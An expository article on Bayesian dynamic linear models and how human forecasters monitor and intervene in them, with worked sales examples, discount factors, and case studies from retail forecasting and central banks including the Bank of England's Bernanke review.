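# Human judgement, intervention and monitoring in Bayesian forecasting systems

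## How a Bayesian model follows and forecasts a series

Bayesian forecasting is a branch of statistics that predicts the next values of a time series, such as a product's weekly sales, by keeping a set of probabilities and revising them with each new observation. The lecture notes *Time series and dynamic linear models* trace it to a 1976 paper by Harrison and Stevens. Jeff Harrison, a statistician at the University of Warwick, later developed the subject with Mike West of Duke University, and their book *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Models* (West and Harrison, 1997) is the standard account. Introducing the first edition in 1989, they credited much of the technical development to the needs of working forecasters.

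Bayesian forecasters of this school hold that a forecast comes from a system made up of a statistical model, the people who run it and the organisation that acts on the results. The people add information that the model's data cannot contain, monitor the model's performance and correct it when it fails. To understand these corrections, one must know how the model behaves without intervention. The model is usually a version of the dynamic linear model (DLM), which in its simplest form is easy enough to work through by hand.

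### A single level

Suppose a company sells roughly 100 units of a product each week. Sales vary randomly around an underlying level that drifts slowly. The company sees only the sales, not the level itself. The level is the model's state, the general name for the unseen quantities a model follows. A richer model's state might also include growth and a seasonal pattern.

A Bayesian describes uncertainty about the state with a probability distribution, called the prior before an observation arrives and the posterior afterwards. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each possible level by the probability of the actual sales figure given that level, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one. The prior also yields a forecast distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of the next observation.

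Two equations define the simplest DLM:

$$Y_t = \mu_t + \nu_t, \qquad \nu_t \sim N(0, V)$$

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \omega_t, \qquad \omega_t \sim N(0, W)$$

Here $N(0,V)$ means a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $V$. In the observation equation, sales in week $t$ are the level $\mu_t$ plus noise with variance $V$, the observation variance. In the evolution equation, the level takes a small random step each week, with variance $W$, the evolution variance.

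Say that last week's posterior for the level had mean $m_{t-1}$ and variance $C_{t-1}$. A week's work then goes as follows.

1. Evolve. The level may have moved, so its variance grows to $R_t = C_{t-1} + W$. Its mean stays put.
2. Forecast. The forecast distribution for sales has mean $f_t = m_{t-1}$ and variance $Q_t = R_t + V$.
3. Observe. The sales figure $Y_t$ arrives, and with it the forecast error $e_t = Y_t - f_t$.
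4. Update. The new mean is $m_t = m_{t-1} + A_t e_t$, where $A_t = R_t/Q_t$, and the new variance is $C_t = A_t V$. This posterior is the starting point for next week.

The updating weight $A_t$ determines how much each new observation changes the estimated level. It lies between 0 and 1, and is the share of the forecast variance that comes from uncertainty about the level rather than noise in the sales. In *Dynamic linear models*, Petris and colleagues rewrite the update as a weighted average, with weight $A_t$ on the new observation and $1 - A_t$ on the old mean. With no noise, $A_t$ would be 1 and each forecast would equal the last observation.

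### The sales example

In this example, the company's level has mean 100 and variance 4, the evolution variance is 1 and the observation variance is 20. Evolution raises the level's variance to 5. The next forecast therefore has mean 100 and variance 5 + 20 = 25, a standard deviation of 5, so about 95 per cent of ordinary weeks should fall between 90 and 110. The updating weight is 5/25, or 0.2. After the update, the level's variance is 0.2 × 20 = 4, the same as at the start, so the variances and the weight will repeat every week from now on.

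That equilibrium is no accident. When $V$ and $W$ are constant the weight settles at a limit that depends only on their ratio $r = W/V$:

$$A = \frac{r}{2}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{4}{r}} - 1\right)$$

and $r = 1/20$ gives 0.2. The lecture slides *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* show the approach to this limit in an example from West and Harrison's book, the monthly sales of a drug called Kurit, whose variances are larger but in the same ratio. The Kurit series begins with a very uncertain level, of variance 400 against an observation variance of 100. The first month's sales accordingly get a weight of 0.80 and the second month's 0.46, and by the tenth month the weight has come down to 0.20. The model learns quickly while its level is uncertain and slowly once it is not.

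If the company now sells 130 units in a week, the error is 30, or six standard deviations, and the level's mean moves to 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 106. The model treats the other 24 units as noise because it allows the level only small weekly steps. The variance of the level is still 4. No sales figure appears in the formulas for $R_t$, $Q_t$, $A_t$ or $C_t$, so the model's stated uncertainty is the same after an extreme week as after an ordinary one.

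In practice $V$ is often unknown, and the model estimates it as data arrive. *Bayesian Forecasting and Dynamic Linear Models* (Oakley, 2019) describes the usual version, in which a large error raises the estimate of $V$ and widens the next forecast. But this version scales all the variances together, so the weight does not change and the level moves no faster.

Moving the level's mean only to 106 was sensible if the 130 was a fluke, but not if demand has changed and sales stay at 130. In that case, the gap of 30 between sales and the mean shrinks by a fifth each week, to 24, 19.2, 15.4 and 12.3. It halves in about three weeks and falls below 3 in eleven. A company that ordered stock to match the forecast mean would run short by 30 units in the first week, 24 in the next, and 150 in all by the time the gap closed.

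### The general form

With more than one unseen quantity the state becomes a column of numbers, $\theta_t$, and the two equations become

$$Y_t = F_t'\theta_t + \nu_t, \qquad \nu_t \sim N(0, V_t)$$

$$\theta_t = G_t\theta_{t-1} + \omega_t, \qquad \omega_t \sim N(0, W_t)$$

The vector $F_t$ picks out how the state enters the observation, and the matrix $G_t$ carries the state forward. For sales with a trend, the state holds a level and a growth rate, and

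$$F = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

so that next week's level is this week's level plus growth, apart from the random steps. Seasonal factors and the effects of price or advertising enter in the same way, and a modeller can stack such components into one larger DLM.

The weekly cycle keeps its shape:

$$a_t = G_t m_{t-1}, \qquad R_t = G_t C_{t-1} G_t' + W_t$$

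$$f_t = F_t' a_t, \qquad Q_t = F_t' R_t F_t + V_t$$

$$e_t = Y_t - f_t, \qquad A_t = R_t F_t / Q_t$$

$$m_t = a_t + A_t e_t, \qquad C_t = R_t - A_t A_t' Q_t$$

Engineers call these equations the Kalman filter. The weight $A_t$ is now a column vector too, with one entry for each part of the state, so a single forecast error revises both level and growth.

All these distributions are conditional on an information set, $D_t$, of everything known at time $t$. In *Bayesian Forecasting of Multivariate Time Series*, West (2019) defines this set to include the observations, the values of predictors, the model's settings and any interventions by the forecaster, so human information has a formal place in the theory.

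Given the variances and matrices, $m_t$ and $C_t$ contain all the information in $D_t$ that is relevant to forecasting. The calculation can therefore resume from the latest time point without reprocessing the history, which *Amortized Bayesian inference for actigraph time sheet data from mobile devices* (2026) mentions as a reason for using the DLM on readings from activity monitors. For the same reason, a forecaster who changes $m_t$ or $C_t$ by judgement changes the forecasts that follow.

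To forecast further ahead, the model repeats the evolution step without observations in between. In the sales example, the mean stays at 100 at every horizon, while the variance $k$ weeks ahead is $4 + k + 20$, which is 28 at four weeks and 34 at ten.

### Discount factors

Someone has to choose $W_t$, which is hard. It is one number for a single level but a six-by-six matrix for a state with six elements, and few sales managers could judge the variance of the weekly drift in a growth rate. *Discount Bayesian models and forecasting* (Ameen, 1984) introduced a class of models to avoid the drawbacks of the earlier specification. These models centre on the discount factor, a number $\delta$ above 0 and no greater than 1 that sets how fast old information loses weight.

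Write $P_t = G_t C_{t-1} G_t'$ for the variance the state would have if it evolved without any random step. Discounting inflates that variance by a fixed proportion:

$$R_t = \frac{P_t}{\delta}, \qquad \text{which is the same as} \qquad W_t = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,P_t$$

The sales example is a discount model with $\delta = 0.8$. The level's variance rises from 4 to 4/0.8 = 5, so the implied evolution variance is 1. *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) describes evolution as raising uncertainty by $100(1-\delta)/\delta$ per cent, which here is 25 per cent a week. For a single level, the weight on each new observation settles at $1 - \delta$. At $\delta = 1$ the level is constant, and the weight falls towards zero as data accumulate.

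*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* (2026) treats $\delta$ as the proportion of information that survives from one time point to the next, which gives a way to choose it. Someone who thinks a tenth of the information is lost in a year would use about 0.948 for half-yearly data and 0.9997 for daily data. Petris and colleagues put the usual range at 0.9 to 0.99, so the company's value of 0.8 discards old information faster than usual.

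Discount factors are still in everyday use. *Bayesian Dynamic Modeling of Realized Volatility in Financial Asset Price Forecasting* (2026) builds its new models of share prices on the standard discount DLM. The software package in *exdqlm* (2026) lets the user give each component of the state its own discount factor, so that a seasonal pattern can change more slowly than a level.

In forecasts several weeks ahead, dividing by $\delta$ again for each week makes the variance grow exponentially. Ten weeks out, the variance of the company's level would be $4/0.8^{10}$, about 37, compared with 14 under a fixed evolution variance of 1. To avoid this, Oakley follows West and Harrison in calculating $W$ once from the current posterior and adding that same amount at each step.

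### Steady or quick

The discount factor alone determines how the model responds to every surprise, and that creates a dilemma. The table compares three discount factors for the company, each after its weight has settled and with an observation variance of 20. The last two columns show the effect of the jump to 130.

| Discount factor | Updating weight | Standard deviation of the forecast | Gap after one week at 130 | Gap after four weeks at 130 |
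|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 4.6 | 28.5 | 24.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 24.0 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 15.0 | 1.9 |

With a factor of 0.5, the model almost catches up within a month. But its forecasts are less precise in ordinary weeks, because half of each random fluctuation goes into the next forecast. A random excess of 5 units raises that forecast by 2.5 units, compared with 0.25 at a factor of 0.95. A model that is steady enough for ordinary weeks, however, adapts slowly after an abrupt change.

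A model can be very slow to adapt when a series changes. Oakley modelled the hourly urine output of patients after heart surgery, and one patient's output rose sharply at hour 20. A static straight-line model, which gives old and new readings equal weight, was still forecasting a decline at hour 35.

A natural response is to let the data pick the discount factor, treating each value as a separate model. The Bayesian tool for this is the Bayes factor, the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) that one model gave to the data divided by the probability that the other gave to them. *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) gives an equivalent definition: it is the number by which one multiplies the prior odds on the two models to get the posterior odds. In a DLM it is easy to compute, since, as West notes, a model's probability for a whole series is the product of its one-step forecast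 densities at the values that occurred:

$$p(Y_1, \dots, Y_n \mid M) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(Y_t \mid D_{t-1}, M)$$

Each week contributes its own ratio, and the ratios multiply up.

*Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models* applies this to 115 months of the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, from 1975 to 1984. The log Bayes factor against a static level was 3.62 for a discount factor of 0.9, 2.89 for 0.8 and 0.96 for 0.7. The data therefore favoured 0.9 over a static level by about 37 to 1, but over 0.8 by only 2 to 1. Petris and colleagues report a similar pattern for annual precipitation at Lake Superior from 1900 to 1986. Mean squared forecast error was lowest at a discount factor of 0.9, where it was 19.9, compared with 20.3 at 0.8, 21.0 at 0.7 and 21.5 for the static model. Some discounting clearly helps in both series, but the exact amount hardly matters.

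Such scores sum over a whole record, however, so where abrupt changes are rare, the ordinary periods can decide them. Suppose the company's steadier model, with factor 0.8, and its quicker one, with factor 0.5, both forecast a mean of 100. A week with sales of 102 favours the steadier model by a Bayes factor of 1.2. A week with sales of 130 favours the quicker one by about 675, enough to turn odds of 100 to 1 on the steadier model into nearly 7 to 1 against it. By then the company has missed the first 30 units, and once sales have settled at their new level, the steadier model is again the better one. The company needs a model that stays steady until the week of the jump and adapts quickly just then, which requires either advance news of the change or a prompt way of detecting it in the forecast errors.

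## Forecasting as the work of an organisation

When weekly sales jump from 100 to 130 units, someone in the company has usually expected it. The salesperson who signed up a large new customer may have known for months when the orders would start. Harrison, West and their collaborators count such people as part of the forecasting system, which consists of the model, its users, their outside information and the decisions it serves.

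The model is only the mathematical part of a forecasting system. In the sales example it consists of two equations, two variances and the current mean and variance of the level. A software package performs the calculations. Two companies can run the same package on the same equations yet have different forecasting systems, because their staff hold different information and face different decisions. A panel of experts, such as the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in the United States in 1968, has people but no common model. Individual panellists may use models, but their average has no state for the next observation to update. *The Role of Models and Probabilities in the Monetary Policy Process* (Sims, 2002) compared the survey's average with the Federal Reserve's forecasts.

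Having a state matters when outside information arrives. Suppose the sales manager expects weekly sales of 130 units from now on, while the model forecasts 100. The manager could override the forecast by publishing 130 instead. This leaves the model unchanged, so its own forecasts will take weeks to catch up and the manager will have to keep correcting them. An intervention changes the model's state, for example by moving the mean of the level to 130, and all later forecasts start from there.

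### How the forecaster entered the theory

The 1976 paper by Harrison and Stevens defined the DLM and stressed the formal inclusion of "the forecaster" in the forecasting system as a major feature of the Bayesian approach. The forecaster's opinion can serve as a prior distribution for the state. The paper also covered multi-process models, which allow for uncertainty about the model itself, more generally than Harrison and Stevens had in 1971.

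West joined Harrison in Warwick's five-person statistics department in the early 1980s. His doctoral work had included monitoring kidney transplant patients. In *A Conversation with Mike West* (Lopes and Ascolani, 2025), he recalls industrial projects with Harrison that applied and extended Bayesian methods for commercial forecasting and monitoring. He also consulted for other companies, and says this was where he "really started to learn statistics". He and Harrison were finishing the first edition of their book when West left for Duke in 1988.

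The University of Warwick still teaches the approach. Its 2024/25 outline for *ST405-15 Bayesian Forecasting and Intervention with Advanced Topics* describes short-term forecasting from "both data and subjective information", and students learn how to intervene in a model in response to outside news.

Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues, including West, restate the idea in *Reply to Discussions of Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting* (2023). They write that the philosophy for decades has been to integrate models with decision makers and with the constraints of the organisation. They want formal monitoring of the forecasts and formal methods for adapting the model afterwards, either by a person's judgement or automatically by a decision rule. They also reject the notion that such models are "updated solely by information in the data". In 1976 the idea was to add a forecaster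 to the model, and by 2023 it had grown to include the various users of a forecast, the limits they work under, and information from other models.

### Management by exception

No organisation can give every series this much attention. A retailer with 5,000 products that spent five minutes a week on each forecast would need about 417 hours a week, more than ten people's full-time work. The school's answer is management by exception, in which the model runs routinely and people step in only when outside news or a monitor gives them a reason to.

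The number of exceptions depends on the threshold for flagging them. If the retailer's monitor flagged every sales figure outside the central 95 per cent of its forecast distribution, it would flag about 250 products in a week when nothing had changed. A threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 14, but would miss smaller changes.

Yanchenko and colleagues describe a similar, automated rule from West's earlier work with Lutz Gruber on models for many series at once. The forecaster keeps the current model, or set of models, unless performance deteriorates or changing the predictors seems likely to improve it.

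For management by exception to work, people must be able to understand the model's parameters. If a sales manager learns that a customer will take 30 more units a week, the manager can add 30 to the model's level, which is measured in units a week. Staff can discuss a growth rate or the effect of a price cut in the same way. In a model with thousands of weights that have no individual meaning, there is no obvious parameter to adjust, and staff may only be able to override the forecast. Interpretable parameters also help when a monitor flags a product. Staff need to ask whether the level has shifted, the seasonal pattern has changed or the clerk has mistyped a figure, because each calls for a different correction.

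### A retailer's revenue

The 2023 statement was a reply to critics of a working application. The year before, the same team had published a model for forecasting the revenue of a large retail company 12 weeks ahead, for groups of stores and for product categories within each group. It works at two levels:

$$\text{Step 1:}\quad p(Y_{t,c} \mid X_{t,c}) \qquad\qquad \text{Step 2:}\quad p(Y_{t,c,z} \mid X_{t,c,z},\, m_{t,c})$$

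Here $Y_{t,c}$ is the revenue of store group $c$ at time $t$, $Y_{t,c,z}$ is the revenue of category $z$ in that group, and the $X$ terms are predictors. The first step fits a dynamic model to each store group and extracts a signal $m_{t,c}$ about price discounts (unrelated to discount factors). The second step adds that signal as a predictor to the model for each category in the group. A single category's sales give a noisy estimate of a promotion's effect, so evidence from the whole group can help. Computers can fit all the store groups in parallel and then all the categories in parallel, which keeps the calculation manageable as the company adds more of either.

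The shared signal benefited some categories more than others. Yanchenko and colleagues suggest that forecasts might improve if information passed only between related store groups and categories, giving alcohol as an example. They would choose these groupings using knowledge of regions and product lines as well as forecasting performance, since several groupings may forecast about equally well.

To save computation, the second step uses a single forecast of $m_{t,c}$ instead of its full distribution. This has a cost, as the standard formula for splitting a variance makes clear:

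$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid m)] + \operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid m])$$

Fixing $m$ at one value removes the last term. Suppose a category's revenue has a standard deviation of 5 when $m$ is known, and uncertainty about $m$ contributes a standard deviation of 3. The true standard deviation is then $\sqrt{25+9}$, or about 5.8, and the shortcut understates it by 14 per cent. Dawid Bernaciak, Jim Griffin and Ioanna Manolopoulou urged the team to treat uncertainty more fully, and the team agreed that testing the shortcut on various measures and decisions could be useful.

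The discussants Chris Glynn, Ida Johnsson and Mingzi Yi pointed out that a statistical model is typically a small part of a business's forecasting, and that staff across the business must be able to interpret the results. Different departments also need different numbers from the same forecast. In the sales example, the forecast has mean 100 and standard deviation 5. A finance department adding up expected revenue needs the mean. A buyer who loses four times as much on a missed sale as on an unsold unit should stock the 80th percentile, about 104. A warehouse manager who wants only a 1 per cent risk of running out of space must plan for about 112.

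Yanchenko and colleagues answer that a full forecast distribution can serve all these users, each with their own loss function. This works mathematically, but it assumes that each department can state its losses and read a distribution, which is partly what worried Glynn and colleagues. Dimitris Korobilis and Santiago Montoya-Blandón also raised the choice of loss function. Retailers commonly judge forecasts by mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the errors as a percentage of the outcomes, but Yanchenko and colleagues had already devised other measures for products that sell in very small numbers.

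Phillip Yelland, who has led forecasting work at several large companies, described "untidier" aspects of retail, including unreliable signals. A model may include a predictor for a promotion, but stores carry out promotions unevenly, campaigns overlap, and nobody knows exactly how customers perceive them. The team agrees and adds that sales data can understate demand. If 130 customers want a product and the shelf holds 110, the record shows sales of 110, and a model that treats sales as demand will underestimate demand. The team proposes causal analysis as a remedy, including a study of a promotions experiment in supermarkets, because sales records from past promotions are not enough to predict what a promotion will do. Graham Sparrow also raised causality, asking whether such models could identify products that sell together or replace each other. He also asked how much a coefficient must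 change before it matters to the business. The team proposes to answer this by linking measures of forecast quality to actual decisions.

Rare events are harder to handle. Mike So and Cathy Chen asked how the model would adapt to something like the COVID-19 pandemic. Yanchenko and colleagues refer to monitoring and intervention, but concede that it is difficult to predict how such an event will affect each store group and category, and that the pattern of sharing between them may have to change. For a single product, the sales manager needs to supply a new level and some idea of its uncertainty. With 50 store groups and 30 categories there are 1,500 levels, and a sensible intervention must also allow for shoppers moving from one category to another. The team says that how best to intervene in a large interdependent system needs further research. This limits the claim that such models are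 open to human information, because a pandemic is the sort of event in which an organisation would want to use that information.

Yelland's other complaint was that users alter the forecasts after the model has produced them. The reply endorses his main points and discusses several at length, but offers no specific remedy for this one. The complaint bears directly on the idea of a forecasting system. If a buyer raises a forecast from 100 to 115 in a spreadsheet, the buyer's reason never reaches the model, so next week's calculation doesn't take it into account. Unless someone keeps both figures, the company cannot find out later whether the change helped. A model can be designed to accept interventions, but whether busy people make them there instead of in the spreadsheet depends on how the company organises its work.

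### Judgement at four central banks

Central banks have long had forecasting systems in this sense, mostly without Bayesian models at the centre. Sims, an economist at Princeton, interviewed staff and a few policymakers at the Swedish Riksbank, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve. Each bank had a primary model of the economy, with about 15 to 40 equations for the behaviour of households, firms and others. Each also had specialists who forecast their own sectors from data and judgement. The Riksbank had 14 of these specialists, including nearly everyone on its monetary policy staff.

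At the Federal Reserve, a group of about four people first set figures for output growth and a few financial variables. The sectoral experts then produced their forecasts, and staff ran these through the primary model to obtain residuals, the gaps between the equations' forecasts and the experts'. A further meeting considered the residuals, and either set of forecasts could be revised. The Bank of England conducted its whole discussion within the primary model, and staff overrode parts of the model by adjusting residuals. For example, if an equation implies wage growth of 3 per cent and the experts expect 4, staff add one percentage point to the equation and solve the model again, so that prices and spending respond to the higher wages.

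Unlike an override of a published number, a residual adjustment has effects that spread through the model. It also leaves a record, and Sims reports that large residuals acted as a check on such revisions. But it falls short of a Bayesian intervention, because it is a single number with no distribution and leaves the equation's coefficients unchanged.

The economists Sims interviewed said that subjective forecasters mainly knew better than the models where the economy stood now. None claimed that they had a subtler understanding of how it worked. These forecasters drew on many sources, some of them not numerical, and knew how early data would feed into the official figures. Several of the economists thought that the advantage lay almost entirely in the current and next quarter, and that the large model could extrapolate more reliably beyond that. Sims found the Federal Reserve's record consistent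 with this view. In DLM terms, the experts supplied a better estimate of the state, which improves forecasts for some time afterwards because most economic variables change slowly.

Sims adds a second use for judgement, in unusual events such as an oil crisis, an attack on a currency or an error in collecting data. These cause large disturbances with a visible explanation. Their effects may last for a longer or shorter time than those of an ordinary disturbance, so past statistical patterns are a poor guide.

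Sims thought all four banks were weakest in their treatment of probability. Their large models had lost their connection with any statistical theory of inference, so the banks had no principled way to combine the models' uncertainty with the judgement of the staff. The Riksbank and the Bank of England published fan charts, which show the likely range of inflation as shaded bands that widen into the future, but they based the bands on policymakers' judgement and used no econometric model. Staff understood that the main uncertainty was about the models' coefficients and which model to believe, but they had no practical method of accounting for it.

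A senior official at the Bank of England told Sims about a reporter who saw a fan chart for output and asked for the probability of two successive quarters of decline. The official could not answer. The Bank had formed a judgement only about the end of the forecast period and had interpolated the rest. In any case, separate bands for each quarter do not determine this probability. If output has a 20 per cent chance of falling in each of two quarters, the chance that it falls in both is 4 per cent if the falls are independent and 20 per cent if they always occur together. A DLM gives a joint distribution for all future periods, from which the probability can be calculated.

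Two economists at the Federal Reserve separately gave Sims another example, from the 1990s, when the bank had to decide whether productivity growth had risen permanently. The economists thought the "scientific" procedure would have been to assume no change until a test rejected that assumption at the 5 per cent level. Policymakers wanted to know how probable the change was, and they weighed that against the consequences of being wrong in either direction. Sims remarks that this is elementary Bayesian decision theory, and he thought it a sad reflection on the teaching of econometrics that staff saw it as unscientific. His later paper *Improving Monetary Policy Models* argues that a probability model should cover uncertainty from every source and include information from outside the data, which is one aspect of what people call judgement.

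### The Bank of England reviews its forecasts

Two decades later, after inflation rose far above its forecasts, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review how it produced and used them. His report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), drew on some 60 interviews and three weeks at the Bank, where he attended the meetings that led up to a policy decision.

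The Bank made a forecast every quarter, over five or six weeks. Staff started from the previous forecast and updated it for new data. They used short-term statistical methods and judgement to set the figures for the current quarter and the next, and the rest of the forecast had to continue from these. This division of labour fits what Sims's interviewees had said about where experts have the advantage. The nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, who set interest rates, then discussed the draft with staff and added their own judgements. For example, members had come to believe that past inflation was pushing up wages by more, and for longer, than the models implied, so they changed the forecasts for both wages and inflation.

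The Bank typically added each round's judgements to those of earlier rounds. Bernanke accepts that judgement must remain central to the process, because models always leave something out, but he worries about judgements that no one re-examines. A constant need to adjust a model's output may be a sign that the model is faulty, and forecasters who make small changes to the last forecast can be slow to recognise that the economy has changed.

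The sales example shows why the form of a judgement matters here. Suppose the manager wrongly expects demand to rise by 10 units. If the manager adds 10 to the level's mean and leaves its variance alone, each week's sales remove a fifth of the remaining error on average, and about 1 unit is left after ten weeks. If the manager instead adds 10 to each published forecast, the error stays at 10 until someone deletes the adjustment. Unlike the spreadsheet in this example, the Bank had a process for correcting judgements, because its staff kept records of them and could propose changes, but this depended on people finding time to review them.

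The Bank's main model, COMPASS, had lost much of its role and served largely as a framework for combining the results of other models and judgements. Staff often had to move figures from one model to another by hand. Bernanke found that the quarterly round left too little time to maintain the models, and that poor maintenance made each round more laborious. This is nearly the opposite of management by exception, in which routine work runs by itself and people attend to what is unusual.

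Bernanke made 12 recommendations, and the Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all of them. He wanted the Bank to improve its software, give staff more time to work on models, and replace or thoroughly revise COMPASS. He also wanted staff to regularly trace large forecast errors to their sources, including faulty judgements. He recommended that the Bank make more use of alternative scenarios, which are forecasts under different assumptions, and drop its fan charts. *Reactions to the Bernanke Review from Bank of England watchers* (Aikman and Barwell, 2026) reports that the fan charts, the scenarios and the state of the infrastructure were major themes in outside specialists' responses.

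The Bank of England's forecast had previously represented the committee's "best collective judgement". By January 2026, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), it was a projection that staff proposed and a majority of the committee considered a reasonable baseline. COMPASS remained the central framework, with a better treatment of energy.

The evaluation, itself a response to Bernanke, recalculates old forecasts with information that arrived later. Inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021. When staff put the actual path of energy prices into the models, it accounted for about half of that error, and other global factors explained most of the rest. This method could not fully explain why inflation then stayed high, and staff suspect that wage and price setting may have changed. An organisation can act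 on this distinction, since only the error that later information cannot explain points to a fault in its models. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the statistical tools, and the Bank also published the code. Later that year the Bank of England (2026) reported good progress on its response to Bernanke, with more changes to come.

In April 2026 the Bank went further and published three scenarios with no central forecast. The only recent precedent was May 2020, when it replaced the central forecast with a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic. Alan Taylor, a member of the committee since 2024, defended the central forecast in June 2026. He argued that scenarios cannot supply a baseline probability distribution or replace a view of where the economy is most likely to go. Taylor (2026), in *Central reservations*, also defends the fan chart,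 which he thinks suffered more from poor inputs than from bad design.

Taylor's account of the old process adds a motive for adjusting forecasts that is unrelated to missing information. The Bank based its forecast on the interest rates that financial markets implied, whether or not the committee expected to set them. If the resulting inflation forecast ended too far from the 2 per cent target, readers would conclude that the committee disagreed with the markets. Taylor says the committee therefore at times made a sizeable judgemental adjustment so that the forecast would send the right signal about policy. Because each forecast built on the one before, these distortions could accumulate. Taylor would give more weight to genuine judgement, informed by a range of simple models, and less to mechanical assumptions. Adjusting a forecast to send a signal makes it harder for a forecasting system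 to learn from its errors, because the published figure is no longer what anyone expected to happen.

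## How a forecaster changes a running model

Suppose the sales manager in the running example learns that a competitor will leave the market next week. The model still forecasts 100 units with a variance of 25, because past sales don't reflect the news. The manager expects the level to rise by 25 units, with a standard deviation of 10. To intervene, the manager enters this guess in the model as a probability distribution, which the model can update as later sales come in.

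*Subjective intervention in formal models* (West and Harrison, 1989) sets out the principles for changing a running model. It gives the theory for using information that arrives before an event, and uses two example series to show why and when a model needs intervention to keep forecasting well. West and Harrison return to the subject in Chapter 11 of their 1997 book. Oakley restates part of that chapter and applies it to hospital patients.

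### Three meanings of "intervention"

In West and Harrison's sense, the forecaster intervenes in the model. When outside information $I_t$ arrives, the forecaster replaces the prior $p(\theta_t \mid D_{t-1})$ with $p(\theta_t \mid D_{t-1}, I_t)$. A company's forecaster can do this when the company has learned something new, without the company having done anything to the market.

Time series textbooks more often use the word for the event itself. In a method that Box and Tiao introduced in 1975, the analyst adds a regression term for an event of known date:

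$$Y_t = \gamma x_t + N_t$$

Here $N_t$ is the series as it would have been without the event and $\gamma$ is the size of the effect. *Intervention Analysis Models and Outlier Detection*, a textbook chapter, describes two simple choices for $x_t$. A pulse equals 1 only in the period of the event, which suits a strike, and a step equals 1 from then on, which suits a new regulation. According to *Intervention Analysis*, a chapter of an online textbook, Box and Tiao wanted to know whether the expected kind of change had occurred and how large it was. An analyst needs data from after the event to answer both questions, so the method offers little help to a manager who must order stock the week before it.

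In causal research, an intervention is an action on the world. *On Counterfactual Interventions in Vector Autoregressive Models* (2024) defines it as replacing the function that gives a variable its value at a particular time. For example, if a company's price normally follows its costs, the manager intervenes by setting it at £8 regardless of costs. *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* (2026) uses a DLM to estimate the effect of an intervention. It fits one DLM to the whole series and then, from the time of the intervention, projects one path with the treatment and another without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the paths.

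West now uses the word "intervention" in both senses. *Compositional Dynamic Modelling for Counterfactual Prediction in Multivariate Time Series* (Li, Tierney and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, develops methods for predicting how several series would have behaved without an intervention. It also proposes a way to monitor the series after the intervention and adapt the models when the series change.

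The two senses of intervention can involve similar algebra, but they treat uncertainty differently. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) considers a vector autoregression, a model that predicts several series from their recent values. An additive intervention adds a known constant to the equations, which shifts the forecast mean but leaves the variance of the forecast errors unchanged. That makes sense for an experimenter who knows the size of the change. The sales manager has only a guess about the competitor's customers, so the forecast variance has to rise as well.

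From here on, "intervention" again means a change to the model.

### Before and after the event

A feed-forward intervention anticipates an event, as when the manager hears about the competitor in advance. A feedback intervention corrects the model after at least one bad forecast. Oakley links both to management by exception, in which outside news prompts feed-forward interventions and a monitor that detects poor forecasts prompts feedback interventions. The same formulas serve both, but a feedback intervention tends to rest on vaguer information, since a forecast error alone does not reveal its cause.

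### Discarding an observation

The simplest intervention is to keep a misleading figure out of the model. Suppose the company sold 130 units last week because a wholesaler bought 30 for a single event. The figure is correct, but it doesn't measure ordinary demand. Oakley gives the medical example of a blocked catheter, which can cause a huge spike in a patient's recorded urine output.

In the DLM, the forecaster discards an observation by treating its variance as infinite:

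$$I_t = \{V_t^{-1} = 0\}$$

As $V_t$ grows, so does the forecast variance $Q_t$, and the updating weight $A_t = R_tF_t/Q_t$ shrinks to zero. The posterior is then the same as the prior:

$$m_t = a_t, \qquad C_t = R_t$$

In the example, the level stays at 100 instead of moving to 106. Its variance is 5 instead of 4, because the company learned nothing about ordinary demand that week. The next observation therefore gets a slightly larger weight, 0.23 instead of 0.20. If the manager only doubts a figure, they can give it a large but finite variance. With $V_t = 100$ for that week, sales of 130 would move the level to 101.4.

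Discarding an observation matters more when the model also estimates the observation variance. As Oakley notes, an observation with infinite variance has no effect on that estimate either. Suppose the company's variance estimate of 20 is based on the equivalent of 20 past observations. After a single forecast error of six standard deviations, the standard update would raise the estimate to about 53, and later forecast intervals would be much too wide because one wholesaler held an event.

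### Adding a shock

When the forecaster expects the state itself to change, the usual method is to add an extra random step, $\xi_t$, to the evolution equation:

$$\theta_t = G_t\theta_{t-1} + \omega_t + \xi_t, \qquad \xi_t \sim N(h_t, H_t)$$

The mean $h_t$ is the expected change and the variance $H_t$ expresses the uncertainty about it. The extra step is independent of everything else in the equation, so means add and variances add:

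$$a_t^* = a_t + h_t, \qquad R_t^* = R_t + H_t$$

The asterisks mark values after the intervention. For the competitor's departure, $h = 25$ and $H = 10^2 = 100$. The level's prior mean goes from 100 to 125 and its variance from 5 to 105. Adding the observation variance of 20 gives a forecast distribution with mean 125 and variance 125, so its central 95 per cent interval runs from about 103 to 147.

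The larger variance also changes the updating weight for the next sales figure to 105/125, or 0.84. If the company then sells 130 units, the forecast error is 5 and the level moves to 125 + 0.84 × 5 = 129.2.

A manager who knows that something is about to change, but not in which direction, can set $h = 0$ and keep $H = 100$. The forecast mean stays at 100 and the forecast variance is again 125. Sales of 130 now produce an error of 30, and the level moves to 100 + 0.84 × 30 = 125.2. The company is still 30 units short in the first week, but only about 5 short in the second.

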